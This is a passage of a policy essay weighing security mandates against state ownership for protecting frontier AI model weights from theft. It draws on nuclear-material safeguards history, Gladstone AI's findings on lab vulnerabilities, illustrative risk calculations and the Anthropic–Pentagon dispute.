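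Mattson considers the evidence of a diversion strong but not conclusive. Victor Gilinsky, a former nuclear regulator, treats the theft as fact in *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored*. A secret 1978 review for Congress left the matter unresolved, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010).

The government did not investigate very hard at first. AEC staff told the commissioners in February 1966 that the government's uranium accounting rested on a "presumption of honesty", so it might miss a deliberate theft. The commission's chairman told Congress the same day that an FBI inquiry was not warranted. When FBI agents interviewed Shapiro that June, they asked about his company's Israeli business but not about the missing uranium. The AEC had a reason to avoid a scandal, because it both promoted and regulated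 the nuclear industry. Walker and Wellock judge that its different jobs proved incompatible.

### How the rules became stricter

The AEC's chairman convened outside experts in August 1966 to review its safeguards, according to *AEC Safeguards Committee Activities* (Lumb, 1967). Tougher rules on physical protection did not appear until November 1973. They covered any licensee with at least 5,000 grams of weapons-usable material, with each gram of plutonium counted as 2.5 grams, according to *AEC Experience Applying Strengthened Physical Protection Requirements*. NUMEC's unexplained loss was almost 19 times that threshold.

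Congress then split the AEC. Since 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has regulated private plants, while another agency, now the Energy Department, has run the weapons complex. The NRC soon began preparing for several insiders working with a well-armed gang, and it required government background investigations of plant workers who could help steal material.

The NRC also acted faster when material went missing. In 1979 a plant in Erwin, Tennessee, could not account for at least 9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the NRC halted production there within weeks. NUMEC had kept operating with a much larger shortage.

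The government's own plants had also lost track of material. In the 1970s Congress pressed for figures on large unexplained losses from the weapons complex, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The figures officials published in August 1977 did not match those they had given Congress, though a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, *Reconciliation of Special Nuclear Material Unaccounted For*, attributed the differences mainly to which materials officials had counted. Such shortages can come from measurement errors as well as theft, so they do not show whether the government or private firms lost more to theft.

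### Guarding weapons-grade uranium today

Two private plants in the United States still process large amounts of highly enriched uranium. Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, and a BWX Technologies plant in Lynchburg, Virginia, both make fuel for the Navy's reactors. Their protection starts with a "design basis threat", a classified description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat. A named security level would similarly define the attackers that an AI lab must be able to defeat.

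The government investigates employees before they can handle the uranium, even if their work involves no classified documents. This is a useful precedent for AI labs, whose weights are mostly unclassified. Workers pass through guarded checkpoints with detectors and follow a two-person rule. Armed guards, alarms and barriers protect the uranium from outsiders.

NRC inspectors check whether these measures work. In 2015 they carried out 15 security inspections at the two plants and recorded four problems, one of them above the lowest level of seriousness, according to RadWaste Monitor. The plants also undergo "force-on-force" exercises, in which a trained team stages an armed attack and the guards try to stop it. The NRC reported to Congress on these exercises again for 2025.

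The testers need supervision too. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Force-on-Force Security Inspections of Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2018) recommended a new procedure to make sure that inspectors protected classified information during the exercises. Anyone who tests an AI lab's defences will likewise collect a list of weaknesses that would be useful to spies.

### Two owners, the same uranium

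GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. It examined government-owned and privately owned sites that held the same kind of weapons-grade material, and found that the government sites had to prepare for a different threat and were better equipped to meet it. The private plants' guards lacked the same legal right to use automatic weapons and deadly force. *U.S. Nuclear Sites Lack Security, GAO Confirms*, an opinion piece in The Hill from a campaign group that wanted tougher rules, claimed that the private plants were preparing for about half as many attackers.

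This is the best evidence in the nuclear record that state ownership brings stronger protection. But GAO traced the gap to different decisions by two agencies. The NRC had limited its threat description to what it thought a private guard force could reasonably handle, and considered anything worse the government's responsibility. GAO recommended a common standard for both kinds of site. The agencies refused, but agreed to work together on testing.

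Congress authorized heavier weapons for private guards in 2005, but the NRC did not finish its general rule until 2023. An AI mandate that took 18 years to fix a known weakness would be useless. The Energy Department was also slow. It took almost two years after the September 2001 attacks to write a new threat description for its own sites, according to GAO's 2004 report *Nuclear Security*.

### Why a count of thefts can mislead

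The known cases are a poor sample for comparing state programmes with private firms, because thefts may go undetected or undisclosed. The CIA learned that its hacking tools had been stolen because WikiLeaks announced it. The agency acknowledged in its review that if a foreign state had taken the tools and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss". A redacted excerpt of that review became public after it was used as evidence in a court case, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. Companies also have reasons to keep a theft quiet, including their share price.

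State programmes probably also attract more attacks than private firms. Suppose spies try to steal from a state laboratory 20 times and succeed twice, and try a private one four times and succeed once. The state laboratory has lost twice as many secrets, but it has stopped 90 per cent of the attempts, compared with 75 per cent at the private one. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many attempts there really are, and even the services do not know about all of them.

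Strict accounting at uranium plants is also only a partial guide to protecting AI. An honest inventory may reveal a theft of uranium because less of it remains, but copying model weights leaves the original untouched. A lab can get a similar check by measuring all the data that leaves its weight enclave.

### Ownership or strictness?

Comparisons within a single organization avoid some of these problems, because the owner stays the same while the security changes. The CIA monitored its main office network but not the one that held its hacking tools, and it lost the tools. The F-35 programme lost data from connected computers but apparently not from isolated ones. Private uranium plants went from one night guard to armed response teams and government inspections while remaining privately owned.

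In each pair, the stricter arrangement did better or at least closed an obvious gap. Strictness therefore explains these cases better than ownership does, although a few examples cannot prove it. Ownership could still matter indirectly if governments consistently set stricter rules for themselves than for private firms. They did so for uranium in 2007, but the CIA and the Office of Personnel Management held themselves to very low standards.

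These cases do not provide the missing estimates of *p*(mandate) and *p*(state). No organization in them is known to have met anything like SL5, and most of the thieves needed far less than an OC5 operation. The Soviet effort against the Manhattan Project, however, was a top priority for a major power, and it succeeded against a wartime state programme. Any estimate of *p*(state) for a nationalized AI lab should therefore be well above zero.

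The most useful warning for a mandate is the NRC's decision to tailor its threat description to what private guards could handle. AI companies will press their regulator to do the same. Congress could prevent that by specifying in the law what kind of attacker the companies must defend against, but the state would then have to supply whatever protection they cannot.

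## What is the strongest case that only state ownership would be enough?

An advocate of state ownership can agree that strict rules protected uranium better than lax ones and still doubt that a private AI lab would ever accept rules strict enough to stop China. The best version of this view rests on four claims. A company racing its competitors will meet the letter of a rule but resist the burden it imposes, whereas a state owner can slow down. Officials cannot rewrite rules as fast as attackers change their methods. Several labs with similar models give a thief several chances. And a state project could move a small team to one isolated site and stop selling access to its model.

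### What Gladstone AI found

The most alarming evidence about private labs comes from *America's Superintelligence Project*, published in April 2025. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI spent 12 months on it and interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals, former state hackers, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they toured an AI data centre with former special forces operators.

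The operators quickly spotted an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could disable the site, which is worth about $2 billion. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. A defence would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, but Gladstone knew of no widely cited security assessment that had considered this kind of attack.

A former OpenAI researcher described two serious flaws at that company. One could give users access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights off the servers unnoticed. The researcher said managers knew about both and left them unfixed for months.

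Nearly all of these witnesses are anonymous, and Gladstone blacked out many technical details, so outsiders cannot check much of this. Gladstone also acknowledged that most labs had improved somewhat since its previous investigation. Above all, its findings describe companies that no law required to do better, so they suggest that *p*(alone), the chance of theft from a lab left to itself, is high, but provide little evidence about *p*(mandate).

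Gladstone proposed a partnership rather than government-run labs. Companies would do the research, and a department, probably the Energy Department, would supervise them and closely monitor security. Gladstone chose this arrangement because most of the energy, defence and security specialists it asked, including some in government, doubted that officials could manage a frontier project day to day. It also wanted excellent security at the existing labs whether or not such a project went ahead.

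One of Gladstone's own interviews supports the specialists' doubts. In December 2024, Energy Department officials told Gladstone that nobody could assemble more than 1 gigawatt of electricity at one site within a couple of years, but people installing gas turbines said 3 to 5 gigawatts was possible. Gladstone guessed that the officials had considered only low-carbon power.

### Would a company obey only the letter of the rule?

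Another former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone that the company's leaders understood the danger from spies but did not care. The researcher guessed that the leaders expected the government to punish them only lightly for bad security, but expected to lose their power and their chance at glory if they fell behind.

Managers who think like that can follow a good rule and still defeat its purpose. Suppose the law requires two people to approve any access to the weights. A lab in a hurry could appoint a second approver who agrees to every request within seconds, and an inspector who read the log would find nothing wrong.

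Heavier penalties would address the expectation of light punishment, but not the careless approver. Inspectors need to see how people actually work to catch that carelessness. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes putting independent examiners inside AI companies, as the government already does with big banks and nuclear power plants. It points out that the Pentagon stations staff in contractors' factories to watch them build weapons. An examiner working at the lab would soon notice if requests were being approved unread. Examiners who stay too long may become friendly with the staff, so the government would have to rotate them.

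Belfield ranks a national project as the most secure of three options, followed by an allied public-private partnership and then a private project. Belfield's reason for ranking a national project first is that it can impose strict standards on staff, buildings and networks. A mandate would also impose such standards, but Belfield does not separately rank a private lab under compulsory SL5. Belfield thinks companies are unlikely to reach SL4 or SL5 unless the government requires them and their competitors to do so and helps them comply.

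It is also doubtful that a state owner would slow down. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that if the government merged the labs to beat China, slowing down at the crucial moment might become politically harder. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at almost any mental task.) The CIA's hacking unit belonged to the state and still put building new tools ahead of protecting them.

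*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* therefore treats the ability to pause as something a government project has to design in. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency halt, and the project would have to show that each new stage was safe before starting it. A board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, could block the project from training a new model. Congress could give a similar board power over private labs.

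State ownership still has one advantage. A regulator that wants a private lab to slow down may have to fight the lab's lawyers for months, while a state that owns the lab can replace its manager, though this helps security only if the state wants to slow down.

### Attackers who change faster than the rules

The cheap attack on the data centre shows why rules lag behind new threats. A regulator could not have required a defence until it learned of the weakness, and a detailed public rule would have revealed the weakness to saboteurs. A state owner could read a secret report about a new method of attack and order a change the same day.

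The state could do the same at a private lab if the law let it issue confidential, binding orders. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 showed how quickly officials can act against a private company.

A mandate could therefore describe the attacker in law, in terms that should seldom need to change, and let the security agency act more quickly by sending labs secret orders about particular weaknesses. A lab that objected would have to comply first and appeal afterwards. Without the right of appeal, officials could use the orders to punish a company they disliked.

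Some weaknesses would remain whoever owned the labs. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 per cent of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server even when it is switched off. An attacker who controlled these chips would have privileged access to the server. Most of the substations that supply electricity to data centres contain Chinese parts. A former intelligence official told Gladstone that the only guaranteed defence was to control the whole supply chain, from the mine to the installed component. Nationalizing the labs would not increase the government's control over that chain, since the labs do not make these parts.

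### Four labs give a thief four chances

The arithmetic supports merging the labs more than one might expect. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four labs has a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one loses them is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. If binding standards cut each lab's risk to 3 per cent, the chance falls to 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11.5 per cent, which is still above the 10 per cent risk at a single lab without those standards.

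A single merged project would be safer than the four regulated labs if its yearly risk of theft were below 11.5 per cent. That risk could be more than three times the risk at any one of the private labs and the country would still be safer. Supporters of the mandate miss this if they compare one private lab with one state lab.

The result assumes that the risks are independent, so a theft at one lab makes a theft at another no more or less likely. It also assumes that all the models, including the merged project's, are equally valuable to the thief, who needs only one. The table shows how low the merged project's risk would have to be if these assumptions changed.

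| Assumption | The merged project wins if its yearly risk is below |
|---|---|
| Independent risks, equally valuable models | 11.5 per cent |
| About two-thirds of each lab's 3 per cent risk comes from a flaw that all four share | 5.9 per cent |
| All of each lab's risk comes from a shared flaw | 3 per cent |
| Only the leading lab's model is worth stealing | 3 per cent |
| Stealing the merged project's model does 1.5 times as much damage | 7.6 per cent |

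The labs are likely to share security flaws, because they buy similar chips and use much of the same software. Shared flaws make thefts happen together. In the extreme case, all four labs lose their weights in three years out of 100, and nobody steals anything in the other 97. If the models are nearly identical, the thief gains little from the last three copies, so having four labs is no worse than having one. Losing everything at once would be much worse if each lab has its own valuable secrets.

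The labs' models may also differ in value. Chinese models lag the American leader by seven months on average, so a model from an American lab equally far behind would give China little it does not already have. The United States would then mainly need to protect the leading lab, and merging the labs would bring the less important labs' secrets into the same organization without making the most important secrets any safer.

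Four labs give a thief four chances only if it has the resources for four attempts. RAND expects a leading cyber power to mount only a few operations of the strongest kind each year. If China could mount just one against an AI lab, it would choose the weakest of the four. A common standard would raise that lab's defences without a merger.

### Is one big project a bigger target?

Forethought accepts that merging the labs into a single project would have security advantages. The project would have fewer separate security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money to spend on security than any one lab, and better access to the government's security services.

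But the merged project would be a more valuable target, so foreign states would probably attack it harder, and they might attack before its defences were finished. A larger project also has more employees whom foreign states could recruit and more buildings to guard. If the merged project grew much larger than the four labs combined, it could be more exposed than they were.

To include these effects in the same illustration, suppose each of the four labs faces one serious operation a year, with a 3 per cent chance of success, and that an operation against the merged project is half as likely to succeed, at 1.5 per cent. If the merged project attracts four operations a year, its annual risk is about 6 per cent, far below the 11.5 per cent for four separate labs. If it attracts eight, its risk is 11.4 per cent, and merging has barely helped. With nine or more, the country would have been safer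 with four labs.

Nobody outside a foreign intelligence service knows how many operations merging the projects into one would provoke. Forethought thinks the weights of a single project would be harder to steal but cannot tell whether that would outweigh the stronger motive to steal them. Its best guess is that several projects could be secure enough, because the government could provide or require strong security. Forethought calls this work a rough research note and says it was not written by security experts.

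They also argue that merging the labs is more likely to stop less skilled thieves, such as criminal groups, than to stop China. Fewer criminal groups could get past the stronger defences, but China has the skill to keep trying, and the merger would give it more reason to. The claim that separate labs give a thief several chances is therefore weakest against China, the country that advocates of state ownership worry about most.

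### One project does not have to belong to the state

A merger changes the number of targets, while nationalization changes the owner, and a government could do either without the other.

| | Several separate labs | One merged project |
|---|---|---|
| **Private owners** | Today's labs under a mandate | One licensed company or consortium |
| **State owner** | Several state labs with separate staff and sites | A single national project |

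If the state bought all four labs and left them where they were, a thief would still have four targets. Part-ownership would change even less. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticizes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50 per cent public stake and discusses reports that the administration was considering taking shares in labs. A public shareholder with that stake would receive half the profits and might appoint directors, but the labs' networks and guards would stay the same unless those directors demanded better ones.

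The government could also license a single private project. Belfield suggests doing this gradually, by selling the most advanced chips to a joint public-private project first, and perhaps later to that project alone. Other companies could build smaller models or adapt the joint project's. American intelligence and security agencies would protect the project's buildings, networks and staff, and private partners would share in the profits.

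The several-targets calculation gives the same result for a licensed consortium as for a national project with equal security. It supports having a single project, but not state ownership of that project. Concerns that have little to do with espionage might justify state ownership, since the owners of a private monopoly would control the country's only frontier models and the government would have no other supplier.

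### Moving a small team to one isolated site

An isolated site could do a great deal to protect secrets that people carry in their heads. Lab researchers told Gladstone that some insights could make training ten times cheaper and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. A spy can hide listening equipment among ordinary businesses in the middle of San Francisco. Gladstone recommends new buildings far from any city, where strangers are easier to notice.

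A private lab would need the same new buildings. Private researchers may also be no harder to move than government ones. Gladstone expects many of the best to move because they think of their work as a calling, but Belfield warns that cramped rooms without windows, bans on personal devices and questions about employees' private lives would seriously hurt recruitment and slow research.

The labs' finances give advocates of state ownership a better argument. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on the risks of depending on other countries' AI, most commercial frontier labs have a level of debt relative to income that few other industries would tolerate. A company with that much debt can hardly stop selling its best product, whereas a state does not have to reassure investors before every decision.

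The state would still have to pay for the project. Gladstone noted that the biggest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost 20 per cent of what Congress allocates each year through its regular spending bills. A national project might cost considerably more, and a budget dispute in Congress could freeze its funding. Gladstone proposed letting private investors keep funding the work and earn a return from any models that the project could sell securely. A state project funded this way would, like a private lab, be under pressure to sell access.

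The government could instead pay a private lab to keep a model offline. It could become the model's only customer, as it was for Lockheed's stealth aircraft, or compensate the lab for lost sales. That would be expensive, but Belfield estimates that buying the companies at market price would cost trillions. A lab may also restrict a model without a subsidy, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The Cairo Review regards that decision as a precedent for state control of releases, because the company had conceded that some abilities are too important for an ordinary product launch.

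The several-targets calculation also leaves out a weakness of a single site, which is that China would know where to attack. Everyone Gladstone consulted agreed that a national project would use too much electricity to hide from China. Splitting it between several campuses would not solve the problem, because intelligence specialists considered the cables between them too vulnerable. Gladstone had already heard how cheaply a saboteur might put a data centre out of action.

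Sabotage could then lead to theft. If the site stopped working for six months, the government would have to either let China catch up or move the work to a less secure data centre, where the weights would be easier to steal. If there were four labs and one stopped working, the other three could carry on. If each site had an independent 5 per cent chance of being out of action in a given year, the chance of losing all four at once would be one in 160,000, compared with one in 20 for a single site. A determined saboteur would probably attack several labs together, so the true difference would be smaller, but having several labs would still give some protection.

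### What could go wrong during the takeover?

All these comparisons assume the state project already exists. The government would first have to take over working labs, and their secrets might be least safe during the takeover.

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former frontier lab employee, imagines how nationalization might go. The government forces Anthropic to change a model against its will, and within a month three or four key researchers leave. Their colleagues have to reorganize, investors lose confidence, and the state guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats. Classified work then divides the staff into those with clearances and those without. The government ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier, because it could not seize the knowledge in people's heads or make them work hard.

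jhallard's story is a thought experiment, mainly about losing the lead in AI, but the same events would also help spies. Researchers who quit would take algorithmic secrets with them, and some might be angry enough to copy files first. New administrators would need access to everything before they knew what normal activity looked like. During the move, the weights might exist at both the old site and the new one, with each site's security team expecting the other to be watching. If Congress debated the takeover for months beforehand, China would know it had to hurry.

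High risk in the year of a state takeover could cancel out the benefit of several safer years afterwards. Suppose, again for illustration, that four labs under a mandate have a combined yearly risk of 11.5 per cent, as before, while a merged state project has a risk of 25 per cent in the year of the takeover and 5 per cent a year after that.

| Chance of at least one theft by the end of | Four labs under a mandate | Takeover and merger |
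|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 11.5 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Year 2 | 21.6 per cent | 28.8 per cent |
| Year 3 | 30.6 per cent | 32.3 per cent |
| Year 4 | 38.6 per cent | 35.7 per cent |

On these numbers, a takeover that began in January 2027 would not come out ahead until 2030. That would be too late if the model most worth stealing arrived in 2027 or 2028, as Aschenbrenner and some lab leaders expect. If the government could keep the first year's risk down to 12 per cent, the takeover would be ahead by the second year. The case for a takeover depends heavily on how well the government carries it out.

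A mandate would also cause some disruption, since the labs would have to move into new buildings and vet their staff. But employees would keep their employer and their shares, and the labs could move one at a time. The government could take a similar approach to a takeover by building the new site first, training the next model there from the start, and leaving the old weights where they were. It could also guarantee researchers' pay so that fewer had a reason to leave.

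jhallard expects the danger from departing staff to shrink as AI takes over more of the research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers can fall apart if the government pushes too hard, but one run by 15 executives with mostly automated research would be more like an ordinary defence contractor. A patient government might therefore find a takeover much easier in a few years. The weights would need protection in the meantime, so even a government that planned to own the labs eventually would have a reason to impose a mandate now.

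## If labs were secure, would the pressure to nationalize them end?

A government may want to own a lab even if nobody is likely to steal its models. It may want to decide how the military uses them, share in the profits, rescue the company from bankruptcy, or take a dangerous technology away from private owners. Good security would not remove any of these reasons, and its cost could strengthen some of them.

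### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most serious confrontation so far was over military use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the amount of surveillance AI makes possible.

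On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

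Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

Lin struck down one of the two designations in San Francisco on 27 August and blocked the wider bans, ruling that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it a reasonable response to the company's refusal.

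On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former officials backed the request and warned of a threat to all defence contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

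The Pentagon had used Claude to analyse intelligence through a system called Maven but has switched to other models, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

### Would better security have prevented it?

While both restrictions were in force, the Pentagon's own counterintelligence agency had already granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The clearance did not mean that Anthropic could protect its weights from a top state attacker, but the Pentagon's complaint was not about theft.

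The Pentagon's one technical allegation was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence before Lin showed that the company cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. An inspector could have established this at the start. A security mandate might therefore have removed one argument for the designation, but it would not have settled who decides what the military may do with Claude.

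Even a lab at SL5 could face the same treatment. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the appeal hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and that description fits every frontier model, however secure the lab is.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supports the Pentagon, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty for military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Commanders need to know that their tools will work, but they can get that assurance by choosing another supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many. Shyam Sankar, technology chief of the defence contractor Palantir, said that replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam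 Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

A mandate therefore does not affect the military reason for nationalization as long as several labs compete. If compliance costs drove all but one or two labs from the frontier, the mandate would strengthen that reason, because the Pentagon would have no other suppliers to turn to.

A dispute over how the government may use a model can also grow into one over how the lab trains it. In jhallard's scenario, the government wins access to an existing model, but better ones surpass it within a quarter. The government then obtains the newest model and finds that it refuses some military requests because of how the lab trained it. Next, the government demands a differently trained model, and it is unclear whether current law lets it compel a company to make a new product.

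### Rescue, profit and private power

Security specialist Bruce Schneier has called for nationalization for reasons other than the risk of theft. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that frontier labs may never make lasting profits, because their models are expensive to train and lose much of their value within months, while open and Chinese competitors only slightly behind give similar models away. If investors abandon OpenAI and Anthropic, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take them over to preserve their useful products and talented teams.

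They would split each company in two. Something like a national laboratory would develop the models, under closer supervision by Congress. The data centres would be publicly owned and charge regulated rates, like water or electricity utilities. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and researchers would earn civil service pay.

A security mandate could make a government rescue more likely by raising the labs' costs, but it could also help the labs if it delayed their imitators. Suppose a lab earns the same profit each month until competitors catch up after seven months. If security raises the cost of developing a model by a fifth, the lab breaks even on the change only if its lead also grows by a fifth, to about eight and a half months. A longer lead is doubtful while competitors can still buy access to the model and distil it.

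The kind of public lab Schneier and Sanders want would also be hard to combine with SL5. They hope democratic oversight would make the most important models "open, transparent and responsive" to the public, whereas a government that nationalized the labs to stop spies would isolate the models and restrict who could study them.

Others want the public to own shares in the labs. President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Better security does not change the case for sharing the profits, but public shares could make a security mandate harder to enforce. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang warns in The Wire China that a government with a stake in a lab may hesitate to act against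 it, and that the lab may become too big to fail. A regulator that suspended the lab's training would hurt the government's own investment. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman objects to private control itself, which better security would leave in place. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and wants the state to seize the companies without rescuing their owners. A mandate could even strengthen Ackerman's case by drawing the companies further into the security establishment.

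### The soft nationalization thesis

The R Street Institute, which opposes government control, says people have demanded such control over each major new technology in the name of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth. If that pattern continues, a government that solves one problem may soon find another reason to intervene.

The soft nationalization thesis is a forecast that a government would combine those interventions until it had the control it wanted over the labs, and would take full ownership only as a last resort. Seizing the labs outright would be slow and expensive, because they have enormous private investment behind them and some belong to much larger companies. The government might instead start by requiring reports, then restrict who can use a model, then influence which lab gets chips or put its own people on the board.

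The main objection is that officials might skip the smaller steps if they became frightened enough. A government convinced that superintelligence would decide the balance of world power might nationalize the labs despite the risk of lawsuits and falling share prices. The thesis is more persuasive if alarm grows over several years than if one sudden breakthrough causes it.

The Cairo Review describes three stages before a formal takeover. The government first learns what the labs are doing, through reports, evaluations and security requirements. It then requires its approval for some training runs and releases. In the third stage, it brings the labs into its own operations, with classified projects, secure sites and priority access to their computers. A security mandate belongs mostly to the first stage, though one that included a power to suspend training would also fall partly under the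 second.

Four kinds of event could push the United States towards the third stage or beyond, and a mandate would affect each differently:

- **A model with alarming abilities.** Security would not make the model less capable, but it could make officials less worried about who else had it.
- **A training run that the government discovers too late.** Registration and inspection would make this less likely.
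- **Military dependence on frontier models.** A mandate could increase it, because the military would trust a well-guarded model with more important work.
- **A shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.** Better security would prevent a breakthrough that relied on stolen weights but not one that China achieved by itself.

### Could a mandate make seizure easier?

Some of the powers that protect a lab would also help a government take it over. For example, an inspector who has spent a year inside a lab knows which engineers keep its systems running. The table lists proposed limits that Congress could attach to these powers.

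| Security measure | How it could help a takeover | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Officials learn how the lab works and where it keeps its weights | Inspectors may gather and share information only for security purposes |
| State-vetted staff | Officials know who is essential and can bar them from their jobs | Written reasons, an independent appeal, and no refusals over lawful political views |
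| Power to suspend training or releases | Officials can cut off income until the owners accept a deal | A maximum of, say, 14 days unless a judge extends it |
| Confidential security orders | Officials can apply pressure that investors and the public never see | A copy of every order to Congress |
| Weights held in a few enclaves | Officials need to secure only a few rooms | The company employs the guards and keeps the encryption keys |

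A mandate also makes a takeover less necessary. The earlier hypothetical figures can be used to compare the two effects. In them, a takeover removes 52 percentage points of risk without a mandate but only four with one. Suppose officials count each percentage point of risk removed as one unit of benefit, value the other reasons for a takeover at 15 units, and expect its drawbacks to equal 40 units.

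Without a mandate, a takeover would be worth 52 + 15 = 67 units to the government, well above its cost. With a mandate in place, it would be worth only 4 + 15 = 19, so the government would leave the lab alone unless the mandate had also cut the cost of a takeover by more than half. But if a war raised the value of the other reasons for a takeover from 15 to 40 units, the total would be 44, and the government would take over the lab even at the original cost.

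Decades of similar controls at the two private plants that process weapons-grade uranium have not led to nationalization, which is somewhat reassuring. But the plants' owners have had no reason to argue with the Navy about how it may use its reactors.

### Do fixed limits restrain officials?

Supporters of a mandate can reply that the government already puts heavy pressure on labs without one. In the Fable 5 episode, Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted officials to a possible way around the model's safeguards. According to the Cairo Review, cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and the White House then seem to have improvised a decision. The Review predicts that soft nationalization will advance more through such crises than through legislation. A statute would at least specify who may give an order, on what grounds and for how long.

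The Anthropic case shows how such limits can work. The law that Lin applied defines a supply-chain risk as a risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary. Before excluding a supplier, the defence secretary must find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must notify Congress. Lin found that Hegseth's actions did not meet these requirements. The record did not describe any less intrusive measure that the Pentagon had considered. The law also did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

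The Washington case is a reason not to rely too much on judges. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with interference in military procurement during a conflict. Judges may defer just as much to an order that the government says will stop Chinese spies.

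Court review can also come too late. Lin's ruling came six months after Trump's order, and Anthropic says its designation cost it billions of dollars. A lab that lost six months of training could fall too far behind to compete before it won in court. Any long suspension should therefore need a judge's approval in advance, though an order to fix a particular flaw should not.

Congress could also state that the mandate gives no power to seize assets, acquire shares or appoint directors. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against the seizure within two months, and several justices noted that Congress had considered granting such a power in 1947 and decided not to. An explicit refusal in an AI statute would give a future court similar evidence.

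A later Congress can change any statute, and jhallard assumes that a government will rewrite the rules if the stakes are high enough. Even so, having to ask Congress would force officials to argue for a takeover openly. For anyone who wants the labs to stay private, a mandate with vague powers and no such limits would be more dangerous than no mandate.

### What secrecy hides

Strict security makes it harder for everyone, not just spies, to see what happens inside a lab. Much of what the public knows about poor security at OpenAI comes from former employees who spoke to Gladstone AI. If the government had classified the details of OpenAI's security, those conversations might have been illegal.

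People with access to the government's most restricted secrets also have to submit related writing for official review before publishing it. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. Staff whose careers depended on a clearance might not have taken that risk. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a clearance denial. An official could therefore withdraw a critic's clearance with little fear that the board would reverse it.

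Secrecy already weakens the restrictions that caused the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and had no technical way to enforce its ban on mass surveillance. If someone had violated it, perhaps only people inside the government would have known.

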